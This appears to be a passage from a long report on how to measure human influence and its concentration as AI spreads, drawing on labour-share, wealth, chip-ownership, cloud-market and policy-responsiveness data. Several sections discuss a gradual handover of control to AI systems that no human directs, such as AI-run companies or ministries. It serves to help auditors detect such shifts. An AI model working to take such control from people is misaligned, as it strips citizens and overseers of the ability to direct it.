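Gallagher and Hanson raised a related objection in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), a review of how well the theory works for autocracies. They doubt that the theory explains much about differences among autocracies, where the winning coalition is especially hard to identify. That is a serious weakness for monitoring a ruler who is replacing her supporters with machines. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a more finely graded measure in 2022, but it helps only if the underlying data record whom the ruler needs.

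The example of the president with the AI police shows how late the original index could respond. Her country scores 1 both before she dismisses the ten commanders and the day after, because she is a civilian who won a contested election, anyone could have stood against her, and the parties still compete. The score falls only after she uses her new power to stop the elections. An auditor could get an earlier signal by looking at what the government still pays people to do, and how many of them would have to stop work for an order to fail.

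## Economic and computing data as indicators

A designer can use many existing records, such as government payrolls, without running her own tests. Statistical agencies regularly publish figures on wages and wealth, and research groups estimate who owns the chips that AI runs on. But nobody collects these data to measure influence. None of the series in the table measures total human influence, and several measure distribution among companies rather than people.

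| Series | Recent value | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay as a share of US business output | 54% (third quarter of 2025) | Part of the spread | Falls equally whoever receives the lost wages |
| Wealth of the richest 1% and 0.1% of US households | About 32% and 14% of the total (third quarter of 2025) | Spread of wealth | Owning shares in a company may bring no control over it |
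| Shareholder votes in AI companies | One person has about 61% at Meta (2025) | Spread of formal control | Private companies rarely publish such figures |
| Sales of AI chips | Nvidia has 83% by value (first quarter of 2026) | Spread among suppliers | Expensive chips count for more |
| Ownership of AI computing capacity | Five companies have 71% (end of 2025) | Spread among owners | Leaves out who uses the chips |
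| Use of AI computing capacity | Five developers probably have under half (end of 2025) | Spread among developers | Leaves out who can withdraw the chips |
| Cloud revenue | Three companies have 61% (third quarter of 2026) | Spread among sellers | About two-thirds of it is not specific to AI |
| Companies that use AI | About 18% in the US (end of 2025) | Neither | A bakery counts as much as a bank |
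| People who use OpenAI's products | Around 1 billion (2026) | Neither | Users don't control the product |

### Where the lost wages go

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% is a share of GDP, which covers more than these businesses, so plotting the two figures as one series would show a fall that did not happen.

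Even a real fall in the labour share is ambiguous. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers' pay drops from $60 billion to $50 billion. The labour share falls by ten percentage points in each row below.

| Who receives the other $10 billion | Richest 1%'s share of wealth | What happens to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people with similar shareholdings | Probably falls | Workers lose leverage, but income stays widely spread |
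| A few owners | Rises | The spread falls |
| Companies run by AI that no human directs | Depends on who owns their shares | The total falls |

Wealth data can distinguish the first row from the second, but they cannot distinguish the third from either, because a company run by AI still legally has shareholders. If the company keeps its profits, its share price rises and statisticians record the shareholders as richer, even if they cannot obtain a dividend or replace the system that runs the company. A handover to AI could therefore appear in the data as a boom in human wealth. To detect the handover, an auditor would have to test whether shareholders can still change what the company does.

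The labour share also moves for reasons unrelated to anyone's influence. AI chips lose value quickly, and the money spent replacing them counts as part of output but not as pay. When companies spend more on replacements, the labour share can fall even if owners get no richer. Huge pay packages raise the labour share, though they go to very few people. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, mentions the ones that Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers in 2025.

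### Wealth and votes

The US Federal Reserve estimates household wealth every quarter in its Distributional Financial Accounts. It combines national totals with a survey that takes place every three years and estimates who owns what between surveys, so a sudden change in ownership could take years to show up properly.

The richest 0.1% also includes more than 130,000 households. If 30 founders of AI companies tripled their fortunes at the expense of the other households in the group, the group's share of wealth would stay the same. That share can also rise without anyone gaining control. If investors become more optimistic about AI, stock prices go up and rich households gain most, but each household still has the same number of shareholder votes.

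Votes can be much more concentrated than wealth. According to Meta's filings for its 2025 shareholder meeting, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes but owned only about 13% of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, he has all the voting power on any question that shareholders decide by simple majority.

At OpenAI, even a list of shareholder votes would not show who controls the board. When the company restructured in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26%. But the foundation appoints the board of directors. A measure that ranked owners by the size of their stakes would put Microsoft first, even though the foundation can replace the board. That power matters more for control, and who holds it is often public even when a private company's list of shareholders is not.

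### Tracing the figures for chips and computing

Stead and Hobbs support their warning about hardware with three figures: Nvidia has 83% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity.

The last figure appears too high. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI puts Meta's share at roughly 10%. That leaves about 61% for the other four, including Oracle, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google together must have owned less than that.

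"Two-thirds" does match two related figures. Epoch AI has also described the five companies' share of computing capacity as about two-thirds. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 68% of spending on cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet). Stead and Hobbs may have combined the number of companies from one source with the kind of capacity from the other.

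The Nvidia figure depends on measuring chips by their price. Nvidia reports its revenue, but somebody has to estimate what its rivals' chips are worth, and Google makes its TPU chips mostly for its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, about a sixteenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Yet *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that TPUs make up about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold so far. Nvidia's share of the existing stock, measured by computing power, must therefore be below 80%, even before counting Amazon's and Huawei's chips.

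The TSMC figure resembles one from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, which put Taiwan's share of factory capacity for the most advanced processors at 92% in 2019. That share was for all of Taiwan, not one company. Stead and Hobbs's figure may have a newer source, but anyone who repeats it should check what it covers.

TSMC also has a different kind of power from Google's. TSMC could stop most of the industry by refusing to make chips, but it can't tell an AI system what to do. In terms of the nine-seat council, it can veto motions but not pass them. A designer shouldn't average TSMC's share with the shares of companies that run AI systems, because the average would measure neither kind of power.

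### The companies that own the chips and the companies that use them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI barely appears in the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for the developers that use the chips. The estimates use the computing power of one Nvidia H100 as their unit, based on how many simple calculations a chip can do per second at its peak.

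| Developer | Capacity used in December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI probably used more computing capacity than any other developer, though the interval for Google DeepMind is wide enough that it may have used more. Google owned the most capacity, with chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, but much of it went to cloud customers and to services such as search and advertising.

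The owner and the user of a rented chip influence different decisions. The user chooses which model to train and what it should do, while the owner can raise the price or refuse to renew the lease. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Ownership data would not show that a different company now decides what those chips do. Usage data would show this transfer, but not that Anthropic had come to depend on a rival. A measure of influence therefore needs both series, as well as the length of the leases if available.

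The usage figures also show that the effective number of holders depends heavily on who is included in the population. Among the five developers, it is 4.5. But Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100s' worth of chips were in operation at the end of 2025, so the five used only about 38%. If the rest was spread very thinly, the effective number for the whole world could be as high as 31. We can't calculate it exactly because nobody has a full list of the other users.

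The ownership data have similar gaps. Epoch AI puts a large minority of chips in a category called "Other" and groups all Chinese companies together. An analyst who treated either group as a single owner would overstate concentration. The data also exclude chips smuggled into China and don't show which country a data centre is in, which matters if the danger is that a government might seize it.

The trend in shares of computing capacity may be more useful than their level. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which the two start at 20% and their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production might not keep up, but it shows why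 a designer should compare growth rates as well as shares.

### An effective number of cloud companies

As a worked example, we can use cloud market shares for the third quarter of 2026 from Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* lists eight companies: Amazon with 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba and Oracle 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each.

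1. The squares of the eight shares add up to 0.134.
2. The remaining 24% of the market belongs to companies that the list leaves out. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing. If each has 2%, they add about 0.005.
3. The Herfindahl index is therefore between 0.134 and 0.139, and the effective number of holders, its inverse, is between 7.2 and 7.5.

The cloud market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal companies. A year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which gives an effective number of companies just below 7 by the same method. Concentration therefore fell slightly in the cloud market, while Epoch AI found that ownership of AI chips became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025.

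The two series differ partly because they cover different things. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that AI-specific services make up only about a third of cloud revenue. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity but does not appear in the cloud figures, because it has no cloud business. Anthropic appears even though it rents most of its chips from other companies in those figures. When a customer pays Anthropic instead of Amazon, the cloud market looks less concentrated, but the work may still run on Amazon's hardware.

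The published shares also need checking. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* states that the top three companies won 67% of spending, then lists shares of 28%, 20% and 15%, which add up to 63%. The higher figure may refer to a narrower part of the market. A designer who used the headline figure for one quarter and the sum of the listed shares for the next would report a fall in concentration caused mostly by the change of definition.

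The effective number also counts companies and not people, so it would miss an investor who owns part of several.

### What a billion users control

AI adoption figures are easy to misread as evidence that AI is spreading power widely. They also depend on how the survey question is worded. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its question from whether companies used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from about 10% to over 17%, though companies had not suddenly changed how they used AI.

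A correct adoption figure still doesn't show who controls the AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI serves around one billion users. An index of how evenly people use its products might show wide and growing equality, although each user can change only what the chatbot does for her. If OpenAI changes how the model answers questions about an election or a rival's product, the answers change for everyone, and most users may not notice.

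In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve its products and the other half for research and development. Half of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents is about 870,000, so each H100's worth of computing power used for products served about 1,150 users. The other 870,000 were available to the company's own researchers and managers.

Wide use can still increase what people are able to do, and users can put pressure on the developer by leaving if a rival offers something as good and they can take their records with them. Better indicators of control would therefore include how many users could switch within a month and whether they can run a comparable model themselves, which depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the developer's. Another would be how often the developer has reversed a decision after users objected.

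### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, propose to measure power more directly. They start from pairs of actors. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they describe the power that one actor, A, has over another, B, along four main dimensions:

- **Bases** are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or computing power. They do nothing by themselves.
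- **Means** are the ways A uses those resources to affect B, such as funding research or passing a law.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability of each of those actions.

For example, an AI company might use its money and expertise (bases) to lobby a parliament (means) over a safety law (scope). If parliament had a 20% chance of weakening the law and lobbying raises that chance to 50%, the degree is 30 percentage points. Kim and colleagues would also record what the company gives up to exert the influence, what parliament gives up by complying, and how many actors the company has power over.

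This is an improvement on the series in the first table, most of which measure only bases, meaning the resources an actor could draw on. We can't tell from a company's share of chips, for example, whether that share led a parliament to change a law.

The paper offers a framework but no measurements yet. To turn it into an index, Kim and colleagues recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts, drawn from technology companies, universities, governments and civil society, would see a summary of everyone's views after each round and revise their answers until these stopped changing. They would answer anonymously, because a famous researcher or a large company might otherwise intimidate the rest of the group. The organisers would also have to balance the membership, because anonymity wouldn't help if one sector's experts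 shared an interest in making their sector look weak.

Most of the work remains. The experts would have to agree on a list of actors, choose indicators and find data for every pair. Somebody would then have to fill gaps in the data, put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and test how much the result depends on those choices. Measuring the degree of influence will probably be the hardest part, because nobody can observe how parliament would have voted without the lobbying.

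The framework's groups are also too broad to show some shifts in influence, and better data would not fix this. The four provisional groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. "Civil society" covers the whole public, so the index could not show that a few wealthy donors had gained influence while other citizens lost it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of the groups is uniform and expect to divide them further.

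The index is also limited as a measure of how much power people hold in total. Kim and colleagues adopt a definition of power as "a relation among human actors", in which the result matches what the powerful actor wants, so an AI system that follows nobody's wishes cannot hold power in the index. If such systems took over a ministry, the index might show that the ministry had lost power, but it could not record where that power went. The index could detect concentration between groups, but it would need to include AI systems as a fifth kind of actor to detect a handover to them.

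### The Tracking AI Influence dashboard

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website with the opposite emphasis, collects indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about gradual disempowerment. Its stated concern is that AI will take over human roles in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making.

Measures of how far AI has taken over these roles can be a warning sign of a handover to AI, but on their own they can't show whether influence is concentrating in fewer people, because they don't track who directs the AI. The same is true of most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues list.

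Labour data come closest to showing how widely influence is spread, because we can link them to income. If the dashboard showed AI's share of paid work alongside the wealth of the richest 0.1%, a rise in both would be a reason to check whether influence is becoming concentrated. For governance and decision-making, the dashboard would need to record who can change the AI system's instructions. For creativity and companionship, it could report how many people choose the rules of the most widely used models. With these additions, one dashboard could track both the total amount of human influence and its spread.

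### What an average can hide

An organisation that has collected all these series will be tempted to average them. Suppose it scores three components from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that people are better off. (The numbers are invented.)

| Component | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use AI | 40 | 85 |
| Workers' share of income | 60 | 50 |
| How evenly companies share AI chips | 50 | 25 |
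| Average | 50 | 53 |

The average rose by three points even though two of its three components fell, one of them by half. People gained a useful product but lost wages and became more dependent on a few suppliers, and a government could present the higher average as progress.

Changing the weights can reverse the conclusion. If the use of AI counts for 20% and the other two components for 40% each, the index falls from 52 to 47. A geometric mean, which penalises low scores, also falls, from 49 to 47. It makes it harder for wider use of AI to offset declines in the other components, but does not prevent it. If everyone used AI, raising the first score to 100, the geometric mean would be 50, higher than in the first year.

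The choice of scale affects how much an indicator counts in an index, even if its stated weight stays the same. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a fall in workers' share from 60% to 57% lowers the indicator's score by three points. If the scale instead runs from the lowest share the designer expects, 50%, to the highest, 65%, the same fall lowers the score by 20 points out of 100. Adding indicators can also change how much each topic counts. There are many surveys of AI use and few records of who can change a model's instructions, so an index that gave every available series equal weight would mostly measure use.

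Kim and colleagues warn that different dimensions of power may not be comparable, and they want to publish a profile of each actor and a written report alongside any summary numbers. They follow a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission's research centre, which includes a step where designers go back to the underlying data to see what is driving the index.

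A designer could add a rule that gains elsewhere cannot override, such as refusing to report an overall improvement in any year when a component fell by more than ten points. In the example, that rule would block the headline improvement because the chip component fell by more than ten points. It would not apply to the workers' loss of exactly ten points, so the designer should still print the components next to the average.

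## Political data as indicators of citizens' influence

People could use wages, wealth and chips to influence a government, but data on these resources do not show whether the government does what people want. Political scientists study this as policy responsiveness, which is how much government decisions change with what a given group of citizens wants. Others ask experts to judge how evenly a country shares political power. Both kinds of data cover ordinary citizens, but neither was designed to distinguish influence lost to AI from influence lost to other people.

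### How researchers measure responsiveness

A researcher starts with a list of proposals, such as a tax cut or a trade agreement. For each one, she finds a survey that asked people whether they supported it, estimates support at different income levels, and checks whether the government adopted it. If the government adopts proposals more often when a group supports them, it is responding to that group or to somebody who agrees with the group.

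In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy preferences with policy outcomes for 1,779 survey questions about US federal policy from 1981 to 2002. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, as a stand-in for economic elites. They also compared how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed each proposal. They counted a proposal as adopted if the change happened within four years.

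| | Estimated effect on its own | Estimated effect with all three in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

If support for a policy among the affluent rises from 20% to 80% and the other groups stay neutral, its estimated chance of adoption rises from about 18% to 45%. The same rise among average citizens leaves it at about 30%. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

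People with little influence over policy can still often get what they want. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens distinguishes a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and the group's wishes. Average and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things, so policy could suit both groups even if only one group influenced it.

### The overlap between average and affluent citizens

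This agreement also makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. Their levels of support correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page adjusted for survey errors that affected both groups. In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals.

Bashir (2015) used simulations to test whether the model gives reliable estimates despite so much overlap. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had an effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of the trials, the model estimated average citizens' effect as essentially zero. Gilens has disputed the simulation, partly because he thinks the artificial data do not match the real data. Bashir also points out that the original model explains less than 10% of the variation in what the government did.

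On the 185 proposals where the majority of affluent citizens disagreed with the majority of average citizens, Branham and colleagues found that the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and average citizens 87 times (47%). The government adopted 37% of the new policies that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only average citizens favoured.

A win rate near 50% could mean either equal influence or no influence. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals. If it had picked 60 at random, average citizens would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, because most proposals would still have failed and average citizens preferred to keep things as they were more often. The actual results were the reverse, so the affluent did slightly better than chance and average citizens slightly worse.

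Win rates also cannot detect a handover of decisions to AI. When two groups disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them gets the outcome it wanted, no matter who or what decides. An AI system that ignored both groups could therefore produce equal win rates, making influence look evenly shared between them.

### How a real effect can disappear

In earlier work, Gilens tried to solve the overlap problem by analysing only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Peter Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026) shows that this restriction can hide a real effect through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes in the combined data.

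The table gives invented adoption rates for two kinds of proposals, with equal numbers of each at 50% support.

| Support among poor people | Affluent people are keener | Poor people are keener | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | No proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | No proposals | 35% | 35% |

Within each kind, 20 points more support among poor people raises the adoption rate by 10 points. In the last column, their support seems to make no difference, because proposals that affluent people like more are more likely to be adopted to begin with and tend to have less support among the poor.

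Enns simulated a government that responded equally to poor and affluent people, with a true effect of 0.164 for each group. In the simulated data, Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as its estimates from the real data, 0.02 and 0.46. When Enns corrected for the difference in starting chances, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

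The corrected figures do not prove that the two groups have equal influence. In another simulation, Enns had the government follow only the affluent, and the corrected method still found an effect of 0.31 for the poor. When the government followed only the poor, the method wrongly found an effect for the affluent. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows, and that the model that includes all groups cannot settle this either, because its results depend on how much shared survey error the researcher assumes.

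Enns does find that policy responds to the public as a whole, even when he accounts for interest groups. The estimated effect is 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. (These figures use a different scale from the earlier ones.)

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), an exchange with Enns, Andrew Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. He finds it hard to believe that influence does not rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agrees, but says data on the 90th percentile cannot show this. An "affluent" household in the study had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two schoolteachers might earn together. Gilens and Page argue that the views of such households are still informative, because the top 2% held views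 much closer to those of the top 10% than to the average person's.

Evidence from other countries also suggests a modest advantage for people with high incomes. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell compared opinion with policy across much of Europe and found that policy matched the wishes of the rich slightly better than those of other people. But their study cannot show who caused the match.

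On balance, the research gives good reason to reject the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but not to estimate precisely how much they have. A designer should therefore not use 0.03 as a baseline and attribute changes from it to AI.

### Do outcomes still follow what elites want?

Even a perfect measure of responsiveness to citizens would fall both if elites gained influence at citizens' expense and if officials deferred to AI systems that follow nobody's wishes. A designer can tell these cases apart by checking whether outcomes still follow elite preferences when citizens' influence falls.

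She can do this by sorting proposals by who wants them (citizens, elites, both or neither) and calculating how often the government adopts each kind. The numbers in the table are invented except in the last column, which combines figures from Bashir and from Branham and colleagues, with the affluent in place of elites.

| Who favours the proposal | At first | After concentration | After a handover to AI | US, 1981–2002 |
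|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% | 40% | About 40% |
| Only elites | 45% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| Only citizens | 35% | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| **Effect of elite support** | 25 points | 40 points | 0 | About 14 points |
| **Effect of citizen support** | 15 points | 0 | 0 | 2–3 points |

To find the effect of citizen support, she compares the first row with the second and the third with the fourth, then averages the two differences. This effect falls from 15 points to zero in both invented scenarios. The effect of elite support rises in one and disappears in the other, so she can use it to tell the scenarios apart.

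Researchers often discard proposals on which everyone agrees, but these are essential for measuring people's influence. If the government is no more likely to adopt proposals that both citizens and elites want than proposals that neither wants, then neither group is influencing its decisions.

The US column is consistent with the affluent having a larger role, but the estimates are rough. Because there are so few disagreements, each effect has a calculated margin of error of about seven points. The true margin is larger because several survey questions can concern the same decision. Bashir found at least nine about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The calculation also treats 51% support the same as 90%.

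These margins would make the test very slow for national laws. A designer who compared two 22-year periods with this much data could probably detect a complete loss of the 14-point effect, but not a fall by half. She would do better with decisions governments make in large numbers, such as building permits or benefit claims. A city might issue thousands of permits a year, and she could compare districts that use AI heavily with similar districts that do not.

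The comparison also depends on how she collects the preferences:

1. She should survey the people who actually hold power, such as ministers, senior officials, large donors and company owners. The 90th percentile is a poor substitute.
2. She should record their views before they see any AI advice. If ministers ask an AI system what to think and then get what they now want, the results will look like strong elite influence even though the AI chose the policy.
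3. She should include proposals on which the groups are likely to disagree, because no formula can separate groups that always want the same thing.
4. She should take some proposals from citizens' own lists. Surveys mostly ask about ideas that are already under discussion, and a commenter on Gelman's post suspects that an idea rarely gets that far without some support among the richest 1%.

Both effects can fall without a handover, because a budget crisis or a hostile court can stop a government from doing what anyone wants. The designer can also record the AI's recommendation and check whether outcomes follow it when citizens and elites both disagree with it. If outcomes do follow it, she still has to check, as with the council's AI adviser, whether the recommendation reflects the wishes of a developer whom her survey of elites left out.

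Elections offer another test, because what the people in charge want changes suddenly when a new party takes office. Suppose new ministers want faster approval of asylum claims, and offices with little AI change their decisions within months while highly automated offices barely change. Then the ministers and the people who voted for them have lost some control over the automated offices. If the automated offices change faster than the others, AI has made the ministers more powerful. Researchers don't need to survey the ministers in either case, because their instructions are usually on record.

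### Where citizens' input could stop mattering

The test can detect that votes no longer affect decisions, but not where in the process they lost their effect. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes government as a loop with three stages. People express their demands through votes, comments and appeals. Institutions weigh these demands and decide. Then they explain their decisions, so that people can challenge them or vote differently next time.

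Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven ways AI could damage this loop. Four of them could make citizens' input matter less while elections continued as normal. The last column adds indicators that an auditor could collect.

| Threat | What could go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Congested bureaucracy | AI makes submissions so cheap that agencies cannot read them all | Share of submissions that affect a decision, by income of the sender |
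| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why an AI system refused a claim | Share of refusals with a reason that an outsider can check |
| Normative centralization | A government buys a model with its developer's values built in | Which of the model's defaults officials can change, and which they have changed |
| Power concentration | The state needs fewer people's work, taxes and military service | Whether decisions still change when people refuse to cooperate |

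An agency can have the first problem even if every AI system behaves well and every submission is honest. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares, but they can no longer tell once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds. If the agency responds with fees or complicated forms, people with money and time will find these easier to deal with, so influence becomes less evenly spread. If it uses AI to sort the submissions, the influence goes to whoever designs the sorting, or to nobody.

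Normative centralization is easier to classify. When a developer's chosen defaults make a model refuse certain requests or frame a policy question in a certain way, the developer gains influence at the government's expense. Influence shifts between humans, and this happens because the model works as intended. Unauditable decisions are harder to interpret because secrecy could hide either that an official controls the system or that nobody does.

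The power-concentration threat extends the argument about oil states to several kinds of leverage. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues follow the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing social power into four kinds: economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, people who lost one kind of leverage could often use another. For example, when rich people captured a government, mass protest or the threat of unrest could restore some balance. Advanced AI could weaken all four kinds together.

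Suppose, again with invented numbers, that citizens have four kinds of leverage, and each independently has a 30% chance of making a government back down. The chance that at least one works is 76% (1 − 0.7^4). If citizens lose one kind completely, that chance falls to 66%. If they keep all four but each has only a 10% chance of working, it falls to 34%. An auditor who waited for any one kind to disappear could miss the more serious loss, so she should track all four and report when they weaken together.

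Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven threats are already visible to some degree. In their draft, they argue from examples and do not measure how much influence citizens have lost. Some of the examples did not need AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with records requests, and staff in places such as Maricopa County had to spend much of their time searching for documents.

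### Early measurements of AI in consultation

Researchers have so far mostly measured how often people and governments use AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies by late 2024. These complaints go to a federal agency, so AI has already changed how some citizens communicate with government. But the estimate does not show whether the complaints became more or less effective. AI may have helped people who write poorly make their case, which would spread influence more widely.

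There is also some evidence about the second stage. In May 2025, the British government reported that its Consult software had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes as officials had. This is reassuring about accuracy, but two summaries with the same themes can still lead to different decisions. The comparison also cannot show what will happen once officials stop doing the work themselves.

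An auditor could test such software by adding a few dozen responses that raise a new and serious objection, and checking whether the objection reaches the minister. She could write the same objection in different styles. If the software passes on the polished versions and drops the clumsy ones, it favours educated people or people with better AI. She would have to remove the test responses before anyone made a real decision.

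### Asking experts how equal power is

Few countries have enough surveys and records for tests of responsiveness. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, covers most of the world by asking experts on each country to rate its politics every year.

For one of its indicators, V-Dem asks experts how political power is distributed by socioeconomic position, and they choose from five descriptions scored 0 to 4. A score of 0 means wealthy people have a virtual monopoly on political power. A score of 2 means people with average or low incomes have some influence, but only on issues that matter less to the wealthy. A score of 4 means wealthy people have no more power than anyone else. V-Dem usually aims for at least five experts per question. It uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and publishes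 an uncertainty range for each score.

This question feeds into a broader measure, the egalitarian component index, which averages three indices:

- equal protection of people's rights;
- equal access to power, which includes the question about wealth along with similar questions about gender and social groups;
- equal distribution of resources, such as education and health care.

The average could hide the change that worries people about AI. If a country scores 0.7 on all three indices, its government might then tax AI companies to pay for excellent schools and hospitals, which raises the third score to 1.0, while ordinary people lose their say, which lowers the second score, access to power, to 0.4. The average would still be 0.7. A designer who wants to track influence should use the question about socioeconomic position, or at least the index of access to power, instead of the full component.

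Even that question has two gaps. It treats wealthy people as one group, so a country's score could stay the same while power passed from a million rich households to five company owners. Like other measures of equality among humans, it also cannot detect a transfer of power to AI. An expert who read the question literally would have to give the top score to a country where nobody, rich or poor, had any power left. V-Dem could fix this second gap by adding a separate question about how much any humans can change what the government's AI systems do.

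V-Dem's best-known figures are less suited to measuring citizens' influence. Its 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in autocracies. Countries are classified mainly by their elections and freedoms, so a country could still count as a democracy while its citizens' votes had less and less effect.

### Can experts' ratings be trusted?

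Researchers also dispute whether experts report a decline because democracy is declining or because the experts have become more pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. News about threats to democracy may have made experts stricter. Alternatively, leaders may have moved to subtler ways of undermining democracy that the objective indicators miss, a possibility Little and Meng do not rule out.

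Researchers from V-Dem replied that the objective indicators leave out much of what democracy means, and that some of them also depend on judgement. A count of election results does not distinguish a government that wins a fair election because it is popular from one that wins an unfair election after taking over the media.

Both sides' concerns apply to AI. Experts who read alarming news about AI every day might lower their ratings before anything has changed in their own country. Objective election data would be least useful in the situation that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, where elections still take place on schedule and governments still lose them, but the winners cannot change what the state does or no longer need to care what voters want.

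A designer could check for growing pessimism by having experts rate the same invented countries every year. V-Dem already uses short descriptions of invented countries to compare how strict different experts are. If ratings of an unchanged description fall by half a point over five years, the designer can use that drop as an estimate of how far the experts' standards have moved and subtract it from the decline they report in real countries. At least one description should be of a country with clean elections and a highly automated government, because experts may have become stricter only about AI.
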